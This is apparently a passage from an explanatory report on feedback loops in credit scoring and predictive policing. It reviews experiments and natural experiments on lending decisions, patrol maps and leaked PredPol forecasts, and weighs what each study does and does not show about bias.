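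*The Illusion of Improvement* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2026) reports this kind of illusion in tests on three sets of real loan data, where accuracy improved over repeated retraining while recall collapsed. Recall is the share of cases of a given kind that a model correctly identifies, so its meaning here depends on whether it counts defaulters or good payers. The 2026 paper links the collapse to a declining ability to screen out defaulters, which is consistent with recall meaning the share of defaulters the model refuses. But *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2025) describes recall as the share of good payers the model approves, and reports that it rose. The 2025 paper is internally inconsistent, however, because its starting figures for one dataset (82% accuracy and about 35% recall, with 78% of customers repaying) are possible only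 if recall refers to defaulters.

The two kinds of recall can move in opposite directions in the same file. Suppose the lender in the last example keeps its original model. It has complete outcomes for the first 1,000 applicants and adds only the approved loans from ten more groups of 1,000. Measured accuracy rises from 82% to 84%. Because refused applicants no longer enter the file, the share of known good payers whom the model approved rises from 95% to almost 100%, while the share of known defaulters whom it refused falls from 36% to 5%.

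*Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle* (Scarone, 2026) describes the experiment in more detail. The simulated lender starts with a random sample of customers whose outcomes are known. In each of ten rounds, it receives new applicants, approves those it predicts will repay, and retrains. One version learns only from approved loans, an "oracle" version learns from every applicant's outcome, and five others use different kinds of reject inference.

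Scarone tracks the share of defaulters in the training data, which should stay near the true rate. In a dataset of Taiwanese credit-card customers, the true rate was 22.0%. After ten rounds with one of the models, the share had fallen to 17.1% for the lender that learned only from approved loans. It had risen to 26.8% for a lender that labelled refused applicants with its own predictions. This form of reject inference therefore produced an error about as large, but in the opposite direction. Fuzzy augmentation and a method called Twins kept the share as close to the true rate as the oracle did.

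The lender that trained on its own predictions nevertheless had the highest accuracy of all seven versions in every configuration. The oracle, which had the best possible data, had lower accuracy than the lender that ignored refused applicants. Anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked a model whose predictions largely matched the ones it had been trained on.

Scarone instead uses Kickout, the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted minus the share who would have repaid. It runs from 1, when every refusal is right, to −1. In the invented example, Kickout falls from 0.33 to −0.13 when the model becomes harsher, a decline that doesn't show up in accuracy on approved loans. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion* also finds a trade-off between standard accuracy and a measure based on Kickout. But Kickout is flawed too, because it counts both kinds of mistake equally. A profit-seeking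 lender rightly refuses some people who would probably repay, and each of those refusals lowers its Kickout on average.

The tests probably understate how much information a real lender lacks, because all three datasets record repayments by people whom some lender had accepted, including those the tests treat as "refused". The tests also don't establish a runaway loop, since ten rounds are too few to show whether the distortion levels off. The results of the 500-round simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues look more like a lasting disadvantage than a runaway loop. The model trained only on accepted applicants slowly improved as its data grew, but it never caught up with a model trained on everyone's outcomes, and its approved loans had a default rate about six percentage points higher on average.

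Scarone and Baeza-Yates propose that the lender approve a small fraction of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and see whether they repay. In their experiments, approving 2% to 5% of these applicants was enough to reveal how badly the loop had distorted the data, at what they call near-zero cost. On the Taiwanese data, approving everyone lowered accuracy by only 1.5% and raised Kickout by 16%, so exploring looked worse on accuracy but better on Kickout.

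Whether 2% is enough depends on how many people the lender refuses. LendingClub would have made about 6,700 extra loans in 2012, enough to measure a default rate of 30% to within about one percentage point. The German bank would have made only 116, with a margin of error of about eight points.

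## Field and natural experiments with patrols

Simulations of predictive policing have to assume how strongly patrols affect police records. Four randomized trials and one natural experiment come closest to measuring that effect.

### The Los Angeles trial

Mohler and colleagues ran the best-known trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, a crime analyst and predictive policing software each drew a map of 20 boxes, and officers received one of the two at random. The maps looked alike, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew there were two kinds. Officers visited the boxes when they had time to spare and logged when they entered and left. The trial covered 510 days.

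The main result is an estimated 7.4% fall in burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles when officers patrolled the software's boxes for an average amount of time. This estimate comes from comparing days when officers spent more or less time in the boxes. On software days, 1,000 extra minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime in the division. On analyst days, the estimated effect was half as large and could easily have been due to chance.

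However, the random draw determined the map but not how long officers spent in the boxes, which depended partly on how busy they were. Days with more crime bring more calls and leave officers less time for the boxes, so patrol time could be lower when crime was higher even if patrols prevented no crime.

Comparing total crime on the two kinds of day avoids this problem. In Foothill and Southwest, the divisions with equal numbers of software days and analyst days, police recorded 1,327 of the targeted crimes on software days and 1,333 on analyst days. These totals show no sign of an advantage for the software, though random variation could hide one of several percent. Brantingham and colleagues later acknowledged that the data were too imprecise to show that the software's maps reduced crime more than the analysts' did. Officers had one of the two maps every day, so the trial also lacks a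 direct comparison with days without maps.

Five of the seven authors held stock in PredPol, including the co-founders Mohler and Brantingham. The other two worked for police forces that took part in the research. Owning stock may influence which comparison the authors emphasize, though it cannot influence the random assignment. The Markup noted in 2021 that there were few independent studies of predictive policing software because the companies had not released their raw data.

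### Arrests on software days and analyst days

Brantingham, Mohler and Matthew Valasik used the Los Angeles trial to test whether the software led to biased arrests. Brantingham and Mohler were also directors of PredPol at the time. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between software days and analyst days, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on software days.

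Inside the boxes, police made about twice as many arrests when they used the software's map, but those boxes also had more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were similar under both maps in two divisions. In Foothill, the rate was 8.5% under the software's map and 14.9% under the other map.

Brantingham and colleagues conclude that the software did not produce biased arrests in this trial. They add that their data cannot show whether arrests were already biased or whether the software increased stops and searches that did not end in arrest.

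The comparison cannot show a feedback loop that builds over years, because both maps drew on the same police records. The software used the past year's records, including those officers made on analyst days, and the analysts studied recent crimes, including those recorded on software days. If years of extra patrols had doubled the recorded crime on one street, the software and the analysts would both have started from the inflated record and might both have sent officers there. Arrests on the street would then have been similar on both kinds of day, however much the loop had contributed to them.

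The trial was also short, lasting 172 days in Foothill, 167 in North Hollywood and 239 in Southwest. Each forecast used a year of data, so even the last forecasts relied partly on data from before the trial. The property crimes in the trial also leave little room for a feedback loop based on incidents discovered by police.

Most of the software's boxes in Southwest were still in place after thirty days, compared with 3% of the analyst's. Over a longer period, any effect of patrols on the records would therefore build up in fewer places under the software. To measure this, researchers would have to assign whole areas to one method or the other for several years and base each area's forecasts on its own records.

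### Shreveport, Philadelphia and Pittsburgh

Researchers in three other cities tested different forecasting systems. In *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014), the research organization RAND examined a seven-month trial in Louisiana. Three police districts received monthly forecasts of property crime for each block, and three used ordinary maps of recent crimes. Both groups had money to pay officers overtime for extra operations.

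RAND found no statistical evidence that the forecasts reduced crime more than the ordinary maps. The trial covered only six districts, so it could have missed a real effect. The hours officers spent on the programme also fell by more than 60% over its course. In two of the districts with forecasts, property crime fell by 35% relative to the comparison districts during the first four months, when the effort was greatest, but the improvement did not last.

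Shreveport's system was more exposed to a feedback loop than the one in Los Angeles. Its inputs included juvenile arrests and calls about disorder as well as past property crimes. In one district, officers went to the flagged blocks to look for truants and drug offences. If they arrested a teenager there, the arrest could raise the block's forecast for later months. RAND did not test for such a loop, but it reported that the predicted hot spots changed little over time, which might reflect a loop or stable patterns of crime.

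Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, tested software called HunchLab, in which they had no financial stake. They randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. One group carried on as usual. In another, officers were told at roll call about the areas where the software predicted crime. The other two groups also had a car dedicated to those areas, marked in one group and unmarked in the other.

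In the three-month phase on property crime, districts with marked cars had 31% fewer crimes in the predicted areas than the control districts, but the plausible range was wide, from 73% fewer to 78% more. HunchLab chose only three blocks per district for each eight-hour shift. Even with the surrounding blocks included, the five control districts recorded just 68 property crimes in the predicted areas during the phase. A follow-up paper, *Was the pope to blame?*, examines how the rarity of crime in such small places leaves a trial without statistical power.

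In a second phase, recorded violent crime in the predicted areas was 24% higher than in the control districts where police used marked cars, and 56% higher where officers were only told about the areas. Extra recording by police could produce this pattern, but so could chance, because the control districts had only 24 violent crimes in the predicted areas over three months.

Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill designed the Pittsburgh forecasts in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) with feedback loops in mind. They predicted only homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault, because police records of these crimes depend less on officers being nearby. They split each of the city's six police zones in half. Every week for a year, officers received the predicted hot spots in only one half of each zone, and the halves took turns.

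The hot spots assigned to officers had 71 serious violent crimes over the year, 25.3% fewer than the 95 in the others. Foot patrols accounted for the reduction, and car patrols had no detectable effect. Because the halves alternated, any lasting effect of patrols on the records would have been spread over both, so this trial could not reveal a slow feedback loop either.

Pittsburgh's police department told officers to talk with residents and avoid zero-tolerance enforcement. During more than 24,000 patrols and the half hour after each one, officers made four arrests, two of them for minor drug offences. Patrols like these would add almost nothing to a database of arrests. In Shreveport, by contrast, officers went looking for people to stop. A department can therefore weaken a feedback loop without changing the software, by changing what officers do in the areas it flags. The Pittsburgh figure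 excludes stops and written reports that did not lead to arrest, so it may understate what the patrols added to police records.

### The boxes that officers stopped receiving

Jabri compared PredPol boxes that officers received with boxes that they did not, in a jurisdiction of more than a million residents. On 20 November 2019, the police department added burglary of homes and businesses to the crime types behind its day-shift forecasts, and officers began to receive boxes based on the longer list. PredPol kept computing the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could see what happened in places that the old forecast rated as high-risk once officers no longer received those boxes.

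The official in charge told Jabri that the change happened randomly, and nothing on the officers' maps drew attention to it. She compared the old boxes from before the change, which officers received, with those from after it, which officers did not receive. The data run from May 2019 to the start of March 2020, just before the pandemic.

Some of the old boxes also appeared on the new map, so officers were still told to go there. Jabri therefore estimated the effect of the new map separately. Boxes that dropped off the map may also have had less burglary than those that stayed, so she compared each box with itself at other times and adjusted for its crime over the previous seven day shifts and twelve months.

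The table gives her estimates per 1,000 boxes, with each box counted once for every shift. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from her standard errors.

| Type of record | Used in the forecast? | Average in predicted boxes | Change when officers received the box | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crime | Yes, but burglary of buildings only after the change | 9.35 | −2.91 | −5.81 to −0.01 |
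| Calls about gunshots | Yes | 0.49 | +0.58 | +0.07 to +1.09 |
| Traffic incidents | No | 1.68 | +0.78 | −0.06 to +1.62 |

Serious crime fell by about 30% of its average, and calls about gunshots roughly doubled. Traffic incidents rose by almost half, but with weaker statistical support. All three estimates have wide uncertainty ranges, so their directions are more reliable than their sizes.

The fall in serious crime does not seem to result from offenders moving to nearby areas. When Jabri included the eight neighbouring boxes, she still found 4.8 fewer crimes per 1,000, a reduction of 19%. This test would not detect offenders who went further away or waited for another shift.

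Jabri also compared boxes just above PredPol's cut-off with boxes just below it, and found a larger reduction, of about 5 crimes per 1,000 boxes. She did not have PredPol's scores, so she trained a neural network to reconstruct them. The method assumes that the reconstruction picks exactly the boxes PredPol chose, but it was right only 92% of the time, and she had to drop the boxes it got wrong. The result is therefore better evidence for the direction of her main estimate than for its size.

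The rise in gunshot calls does not necessarily mean there was more shooting. Residents may be more willing to call when officers are nearby, and officers may report shots they hear. Traffic incidents often begin when an officer stops a driver, so more officers can lead to more incidents even if driving does not change.

### Which way the loop turns

Suppose two boxes would each produce ten records a month without patrols, and the software sends its one patrol to whichever box had more records last month. If the records are burglaries and a patrol reduces them by 30%, the patrolled box has seven and the other has ten. The patrol moves to the other box and returns a month later. If the records are of a kind that doubles under patrol, the patrolled box has twenty and keeps its patrol indefinitely, although the two boxes are identical.

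The same percentages determine how large an error each loop can sustain. For burglary, a box keeps its patrol only if it has at least 43% more crime than the other box, because 70% of its burglaries must still exceed the other box's total. If a patrol doubles the recorded incidents, a box keeps it unless the other box has more than twice as many true incidents. PredPol uses a year of data instead of a month, so its map would respond more slowly in both cases.

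For burglary, then, deterrence can make the loop correct itself, because a patrol in the wrong place reduces the records that would keep it there. The forecast may still be inaccurate, since seven burglaries under patrol understate the risk the box would face if the officers left. For offences that are recorded mainly because an officer is present, patrols can generate records that lead to more patrols in the same place.

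Most forecasts use several kinds of record, so whether patrols raise or lower the total depends on the mix. If patrols cut one kind by 30% and double another, the two effects cancel when the second kind makes up about 23% of an unpatrolled box's records. The boxes Jabri studied had about one gunshot call for every 19 serious crimes. Delivering 1,000 boxes removed about 2.9 serious crimes from the records and added about 0.6 gunshot calls. If the software counted every record equally, the loop there tended to move patrols away from places they had just visited, while a forecast based on gunshot calls alone would have tended to send them back.

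Jabri did not estimate the effect on drug offences, the subject of the Oakland simulation, but she cites 2020 research by Aaron Chalfin and colleagues on the size of whole police forces. Larger forces reduced serious crime but increased the number of low-level offences such as drug possession and disorderly conduct, especially for Black people.

Her figures also suggest that the loop was slow. A box given to officers on every day shift would have about one fewer serious crime on record per year and one extra gunshot call roughly every five years. Nearly half of the boxes that the old forecast selected during the study were on its list for fewer than six day shifts, and only about 6% were on it for more than 100. For most boxes, patrols changed the records too little to influence later forecasts much. A loop of this strength would matter mainly in the few boxes that stay on the map for months.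 The loop could be much faster for offences that officers find more often than they hear gunshots.

### Arrests by race

Sending officers to the boxes also widened the gap in arrests between Black and white people. Jabri estimates that without the patrols, police would have arrested 0.99 Black people and 0.41 white people for serious violent crimes per 1,000 boxes. With the patrols, these arrests fell by about four-fifths for white people but by less than a tenth for Black people.

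Including the neighbouring boxes strengthens the statistical evidence for this gap. Arrests of white people there fell by about two-thirds, while the estimate for Black people was an increase of about a quarter, which could be due to chance. Traffic arrests also rose disproportionately for Black people. Jabri found no significant difference between the groups for serious property crime.

These findings are compatible with the Los Angeles results. Brantingham and colleagues compared two maps that both sent officers to boxes, whereas Jabri compared boxes assigned to officers with unassigned boxes. If focused patrols widen the gap no matter who draws the map, the difference would appear in her comparison but not in theirs.

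This jurisdiction's forecasts used crime reports and calls, not arrests, so the wider gap in arrests does not by itself create a feedback loop. It could in a system like Shreveport's, where juvenile arrests helped determine the next forecast.

### What the natural experiment leaves open

The jurisdiction did not record the positions of its patrol cars, so Jabri measured the effect of putting a box on the officers' map, whether or not anyone went there. If officers skipped many of the boxes, the effect of an actual visit would be larger than her estimates. She treats the rise in gunshot calls as evidence that officers visited the boxes, but it cannot show how often or for how long.

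The study covers one jurisdiction, with about six months of data before the change and a little over three months after it. It measures how patrols changed the records, but not whether those records changed where later forecasts placed the boxes. Jabri promised not to name the jurisdiction, which makes it harder for others to repeat the analysis. In the 2023 paper, she said she planned to extend the study using similar data from other American cities.

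Officers in the Los Angeles trial did record some of the missing information by logging their time in each box. Mohler and colleagues suggested that future forecasting models might include the times and locations of patrols. Such a model could begin to distinguish a block with little crime from one where officers had prevented crime.

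## Field and natural experiments with credit

People with bad credit records are more likely than others to fall behind on their next loan. Their records may identify people whose finances are already fragile. Lenders who see the records may also make those finances worse by refusing loans or charging more for them, and only this second effect creates a feedback loop. To separate the two explanations, researchers need cases in which the lender's decision or the record changed while the borrower stayed the same.

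### A second look at refused applicants

For *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2008) worked with a South African company that made four-month loans to working people at an annual rate of 200%. The median loan in their trial was $127, about 40% of the median borrower's monthly income. Over two months in late 2004, loan officers at eight branches approved 1,405 new customers, refused 705 outright for reasons such as suspected fraud, and marked 787 as marginal refusals. A computer then randomly selected 325 of the marginal applicants for the officers to approve, with better odds for those with higher credit scores. The officers had a financial incentive to avoid risky loans, and they lent to only 172 of the 325.

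| | Marginal applicants | Applicants approved as usual |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid in full, all | 71.5% | 76.4% |
| Repaid in full, low credit score | 75.3% | 69.2% |
| Repaid in full, high credit score | 67.8% | 78.3% |
| Profit per loan after staff costs | $32 | $45 |

The marginal loans were less profitable than the usual ones but still made money. A customer who borrowed 1,000 rand and repaid on schedule paid 470 rand in interest. The company would therefore have broken even, before staff costs, if 68% of borrowers had repaid and the rest had paid back nothing. Among people with low scores, the applicants the officers had first refused repaid slightly more often than those they had approved. There were only 85 such loans, so the difference could be chance. Either way, the results don't show that the officers could tell which low-score customers would repay.

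These results apply only to applicants near the cut-off. The officers considered the 172 borrowers the safest of the marginal group, and nobody lent to the 705. At Monedo, which did no such screening, two-thirds of the random sample defaulted.

### What the loans did for the borrowers

Six to twelve months after the applications, a survey firm that did not know about the trial interviewed 626 of the 787 households. Applicants who got a second look were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job than those in the control group, and their households were 6 points less likely to have gone hungry in the past month. An index combining all the outcomes was 0.07 standard deviations higher. Mental health was the exception, with some evidence of more stress.

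The direction of the trial's effect on employment is more credible than its size. About half of the second-look group never received a loan, so the effect on actual borrowers should be roughly twice the effect on the whole group. That would be more than 20 percentage points, which is hard to believe of a $127 loan. Everyone in the trial had a job when they applied, so the loans may have helped people keep their jobs, for instance by paying for transport to work. But when interviewers asked about job histories, the second-look group was only 2.8 percentage points less likely to have left a job.

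Other lenders replaced some of the loans that the control group missed, so competition weakened the effect of a refusal but did not remove it. For every three additional loans that second-look households reported from small-loan companies, they reported about one fewer from banks, shops and charities.

Karlan and Zinman also obtained credit bureau records for nearly all the applicants. After 13 to 15 months, roughly 16% of the control group had too little history for an ordinary score. The share in the second-look group was 6.7 percentage points lower, and a year later the gap was still 5.9 points. The loans therefore gave some people a usable record. They neither improved nor damaged the average score, which was almost identical in the two groups at both dates.

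The benefits may not extend to other kinds of borrowing. In *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2010) randomly approved loans for small-business owners in Manila who were near a lender's cut-off. They found no support for the usual claim that such loans raise profits, business size and household consumption.

### Loans designed to build a record

With a credit-builder loan, the lender keeps the money in a locked account while the customer makes monthly payments. The lender reports those payments to the credit bureaus and releases the money at the end of the loan, so the customer gets a payment history before having any of the money to spend.

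Burke, Jamison and colleagues (2022), in *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, tested a credit-builder loan with a credit union in St. Louis. The researchers randomly encouraged some of the 1,531 members who had expressed interest in the loan to take it up. On average, the loan changed neither members' chances of having a credit score nor the scores themselves.

Burke and colleagues found that this average combined opposite effects. Members with no outstanding loans at the start fared better, while those who already had loans fared worse. The harm came from missed payments on the older loans, which added new bad marks to records that members were trying to repair. This suggests that even a modest extra monthly payment was more than some of them could manage.

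The scores of members who took the loan improved relative to those of members who did not, so a simple comparison would have suggested that the loan raised scores. Because the loan itself had no average effect, Burke and colleagues attribute the improvement to the kind of person who takes one. A lender could therefore learn something about a person from her decision to sign up, even if signing up did nothing for her. The researchers also found tentative signs that the loan made credit scores less accurate in some cases.

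### When a bankruptcy disappears from the file

American credit bureaus delete bankruptcies from credit files on a fixed schedule. Under Chapter 7 of the bankruptcy code, a debtor gives up assets above a legal limit and most of her debts are cancelled. The bankruptcy stays on her file for ten years. Under Chapter 13, she repays part of her debts over three to five years, and a completed bankruptcy usually stays on file for seven. On the day the record is deleted, she looks safer to lenders although nothing about her has changed.

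In *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, Musto (2004) followed 44,353 people with Chapter 7 bankruptcy flags on their credit files and 20,000 without them from 1994 to 1997. Former bankrupts whose scores were already near the middle of the general population moved ahead of another 19% of that population in the year the flag disappeared. Their credit card limits rose by about $1,800. People in the lowest tenth gained almost nothing, because the rest of their file was also poor.

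In a smaller panel with monthly data, the gain vanished within a year, and after 18 months scores were lower than the starting scores predicted. In the main panel, people whose bankruptcy flags had been removed ended up with about $8,200 more debt than their earlier scores and borrowing predicted, and they were more likely to be behind on payments. Musto concludes that hiding the bankruptcy led to too much credit and eventually more default.

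Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020), in *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, reached a milder conclusion with a better comparison. Musto compared former bankrupts with people who had no bankruptcy on file, and the two groups may differ in ways a credit score does not capture. Dobbie and colleagues compared Chapter 13 filers, who lost their bankruptcy flags after seven years, with Chapter 7 filers, who kept theirs for ten. The two groups' scores had moved in parallel until the Chapter 13 filers lost their flags. The credit data cover roughly 300,000 people.

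Losing the flag raised scores by an average of 9.4 points in the first year, 5.5 in the second and 2.2 in the third, from a starting average of 594. But credit card limits kept growing, and after three years they were $1,328 higher, an increase of almost half. Card debt was $781 higher. Dobbie and colleagues found no sign of the later harm that Musto reported, although their comparison ends after three years, when the Chapter 7 flags disappear too.

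Whether people kept the gain depended on the rest of their credit file. In an earlier version of the study, Dobbie and colleagues divided the filers into quarters by predicted score. The highest quarter kept most of the gain, while the lowest fell below the comparison group after two to three years.

The fading gain also helps classify the loop. The gap between the groups shrank to 59% of its first-year size in the second year, and to 40% of its second-year size in the third. If a better score had led to better treatment, and better treatment to a still better score, the gap could have widened every year. In the terms used for bounded loops, the carry-over $g$ was around one half, well below the level at which an error would run away. Some of the decline may be mechanical, because opening new accounts lowers a score for a while.

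### Does the flag cause trouble or predict it?

Dobbie and colleagues also tested whether a bankruptcy still predicts default once lenders can no longer see it. People whose bankruptcy flag had recently been deleted were 5.2 percentage points more likely to miss credit card payments over the next three years than people with similar scores and no bankruptcy, whose rate was 19.3%. For mortgages, the difference was 11.1 points, and the rate for people without a bankruptcy was 11.7%.

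New lenders did not see the flag, so they could not have caused this difference by reacting to it. The flag therefore contains information about risk, and much of what looks like a self-fulfilling prophecy is prediction. However, the test cannot rule out that seven years of refusals and expensive loans had already left some people with smaller savings and more fragile finances.

A bad record could also hurt borrowers in the job market, since some employers check credit reports. Dobbie and colleagues linked bankruptcies to tax records for 3.5 million people and found that removing the bankruptcy flag from a credit report had almost no effect on employment. Their estimates rule out an increase of more than about 0.4 percentage points three years after removal. Hidden flags did not predict who would keep a job, so employers had little reason to consider them.

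In Sweden, by contrast, Bos and Liberman found that people whose defaults disappeared from the register sooner were more likely to have a job and earned more. Dobbie and colleagues cite a later estimate from the same research, which puts the gain in employment at about 3 percentage points over the following year. Dobbie and colleagues suggest that a default is a much worse signal in Sweden because it is rarer there. Around 2008, fewer than 1% of Swedish households were behind on a mortgage, and a similar share were behind on other loans, whereas about 21% of American households were late on some debt payment.

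### Chile deletes the defaults of 2.8 million people

When one person's flag disappears, lenders treat everyone else as before, but after a mass deletion they can no longer tell millions of people apart. Suppose 100 applicants look alike except that 30 have an old default. Those 30 default 30% of the time, and the other 70 default 10% of the time. Once the old defaults are hidden, a lender sees a 16% risk for all 100 applicants, which is much too low for the 30 and too high for the 70.

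In February 2012, a new Chilean law forced credit bureaus to stop reporting the defaults of everyone whose overdue debts totaled less than 2.5 million pesos, or about $5,000. This covered 2.8 million people, 21% of the adult population. Banks could still see defaults on bank loans but could no longer see those on store cards, student loans and other non-bank debts.

In *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information*, Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018) had access to the deleted records. They trained one model to predict default with the records and another without them, and used the difference between their predictions to estimate how each person's apparent risk had changed. They then compared borrowing over the next six months between people whose apparent risk had changed and people whose apparent risk had stayed the same.

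People who now looked safer borrowed 11.8% more, while people who now looked riskier borrowed 6.4% less. Because the second group was larger and borrowed more to begin with, total borrowing by the two groups fell by 3.5%. Apparent risk rose most for poorer people with short borrowing histories and no defaults. They resembled the people whose defaults had been removed from the registry, and could no longer use it to show that they had not defaulted themselves. The median interest rate on small loans also rose by about 4 percentage points, from 26%.

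The law deleted old defaults once, but new ones were still recorded. Within three years, the number of people in the registry had almost returned to its earlier level and was still rising. Liberman and colleagues note that many people whose records had been cleared defaulted on new debts. But they estimate that changes in the amount borrowed had little effect on default rates, so there is no clear sign that the extra credit caused or prevented defaults.

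Two American studies also found that deletion redistributes credit. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* examines a 2017 purge of public records other than bankruptcies. A year later, people who had lost a record were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card, and both their card limits and card debt had risen by 6%. Among people who had never had a record, credit shifted away from the parts of the market where such records had been common. In *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets*, Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2022) estimate that deleting bankruptcy flags substantially benefits former bankrupts at a modest cost. This balance is more favourable than the overall loss that Liberman and colleagues calculate for Chile.

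### Do high interest rates cause default?

Lenders charge riskier borrowers higher interest rates, so higher rates would be correlated with default even if they didn't cause it. Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards*, measured the effect of rates on default with a large randomized trial in Mexico, using a credit card that accounted for 15% of all first-time formal loans in the country. Over 26 months, 19% of the cardholders defaulted. Cutting the annual interest rate by 30 percentage points lowered default by 2.5 percentage points, but had no effect on default among the newest borrowers.

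Expensive credit does cause default, but the effect is small for such a large change in interest rates. Castellanos and colleagues found that losing a job raised default about seven times as much, and that new borrowers lost their jobs more often than others. They attribute the larger effect of job loss to cash flow, since cutting the interest rate by 30 percentage points saves $25 a month on a debt of $1,000, while losing a job takes away a whole wage. They also found that doubling the minimum monthly payment raised default by 0.8 percentage points during the trial and lowered it by 1 point afterwards, perhaps because cardholders had paid off more of their debt.

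These figures allow a rough estimate of the pricing loop's strength. Each additional point of interest raised default by about one-twelfth of a point. Suppose a lender adds one point of interest for every point of default it expects, and wrongly believes that a borrower's risk is 12 points higher than it is. The higher rate would raise her actual risk by about one point. If the lender kept raising the rate to match, the total increase in risk would settle at about 1.1 points, less than a tenth of the 12 points it wrongly predicted.

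The loop could be stronger for instalment loans, where the interest rate affects the required payment more. On the South African loans, halving the interest would have cut each monthly payment by 16%.

### How strong the three lending loops are

The loop through missing outcomes is the hardest for a lender to notice. The South African company had operated for more than 20 years and was among the most profitable in its market, yet it was turning away profitable customers. Its managers suspected this but needed a trial to confirm it. The error was modest, at $32 of lost profit per loan, and Monedo's results suggest that lenders are usually right about applicants further below the cut-off. None of these experiments shows whether the error grows as a lender retrains its model. The South African company became part of a bank in 2005, before it could apply the results.

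The thin-file loop affects fewer people, but they escape it slowly. In the South African control group, the share without an ordinary score fell only from about 16% to 14% in a year. A single small loan was enough to give some of them a score, and having one raised an applicant's chance of approval at that company by 19%. Based on the St. Louis results, this remedy suits only people who can afford another monthly payment. For someone already in debt, the debt may be a bigger problem than the lack of a good score.

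The feedback loop through worsened finances looks weak where researchers have measured it best, in credit card pricing and the American job market. Being refused credit may do more harm than being charged a high price for it, since a refusal can leave someone without the money to get to work. The evidence for this comes mainly from one trial of 787 people, and the trial's largest estimate is its least plausible.

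## What records of deployed policing systems show

Few police departments have given outsiders as much access to their forecasts as the one Jabri studied. Most of what the public knows about everyday use of these forecasts comes from leaked files, records requests and lawsuits.

### 5.9 million leaked predictions

PredPol accidentally exposed its forecasts for dozens of police departments in a cloud folder without a password. Gizmodo, a technology news site, found the folder through a link on the Los Angeles police website. Gizmodo and The Markup kept the forecasts for 38 American city and county agencies that had at least six months of data, and dropped any made outside the agencies' contract dates. That left 5.9 million forecasts from February 2018 to January 2021.

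The most recent census figures on race and income covered block groups, areas of 600 to 3,000 people that are much larger than PredPol's boxes. The reporters counted the predictions in each block group, then compared the most-targeted and least-targeted 5% of block groups with the jurisdiction as a whole. The table shows in how many of the 38 jurisdictions each demographic group made up a larger share of residents in those block groups than in the whole jurisdiction.

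| Residents | Most-targeted areas | Least-targeted areas |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 25 | 6 |
| Latino | 21 | 7 |
| White | 8 | 28 |

Households earning less than $45,000 a year were over-represented in the most-targeted areas of 27 jurisdictions. The pattern was widespread, but the correlations with race were weak. In the median jurisdiction, an area's predictions had a correlation of 0.16 with its Black share of residents and −0.26 with its white share. About ten jurisdictions did not follow the trend. In Farmers Branch, Texas, for example, many predictions fell on the car parks of shopping centres, and the study counted them as targeting the affluent residents nearby.

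The Markup also found four agencies in the files that forecast drug crime, although PredPol's defenders had said, in the dispute over Lum and Isaac's Oakland simulation, that its customers did not. One of the four, Piscataway in New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 drug predictions, as well as predictions for drunk driving and traffic offences. In all three categories, police discover most of the recorded incidents themselves. PredPol's chief executive said that the company advised against using these categories but let each department decide.

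### Whether officers went to the boxes

A prediction can affect the records only if officers act on it. PredPol's software could log when officers entered a prediction box and how long they stayed, but nearly every agency refused to release these logs or said it had none. Portage, Michigan, released two days' worth. In Los Angeles, the police commission's inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at most locations and more than an hour at some. Police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said they had never passed the predictions on to individual officers.

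In all eleven agencies that released arrest records, the most-targeted areas already had more arrests per resident than the jurisdiction as a whole, so the software largely recommended places where police were active anyway. Arrests there were no more common on days with a prediction than on days without one. Officers may have ignored the forecasts, or patrols may have deterred about as many arrestable offences as they uncovered.

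Records from Buena Vista, a low-income housing complex in Elgin, Illinois, come closest to showing a feedback loop. Police made 121 arrests there in less than three years, many for domestic abuse and some for minor offences such as trespassing. Elgin's deputy police chief confirmed that the prediction software used data on these incidents and on emergency calls. The software predicted about 2,900 crimes at the complex over 29 months, compared with 154 in a mostly white area four miles away. But he said officers spent time at Buena Vista because of police programmes focused on the complex, not because of the predictions. If he is right, police activity affected the predictions but not the other way round, so there was no feedback loop.

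### Could the disparity reflect real crime?

The journalist Jesse Singal objected that an accurate forecast would also produce unequal targeting, because poorer neighbourhoods have more crime. He also points out in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims* (2022) that the 2021 investigation did not test whether the predictions came true. PredPol's chief executive similarly said that areas with more boxes were those where residents reported more crime.

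The Markup had stressed that white victims report violent crime less often than Black victims, which would tilt the forecasts towards Black neighbourhoods. Singal replied that this gap is small compared with the gap in victimization, and his figures support him. In the federal survey for 2006 to 2010, Black victims reported 54% of violent crimes and white victims 46%. In 2008, Black Americans were about 2.2 times as likely as white Americans to be victims of a completed violent crime. Together, these figures imply that police would hear of about 2.6 times as many violent crimes per Black resident as per white resident, so unequal reporting exaggerates an existing difference in victimization.

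These national averages, however, can't show whether a particular block had as much crime as its predictions implied. PredPol's ranking also magnifies small differences. If one block averages eleven crimes a year and another ten, and the map has room for only one of them, the first may appear on most days and the second hardly ever. Buena Vista's 2,900 predictions therefore do not imply that it had 19 times as much crime as the area with 154.

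Unequal targeting alone does not prove that the forecasts were wrong. But a feedback loop can occur even when crime rates really do differ. In the urn model, the area with more crime ends up with every patrol.

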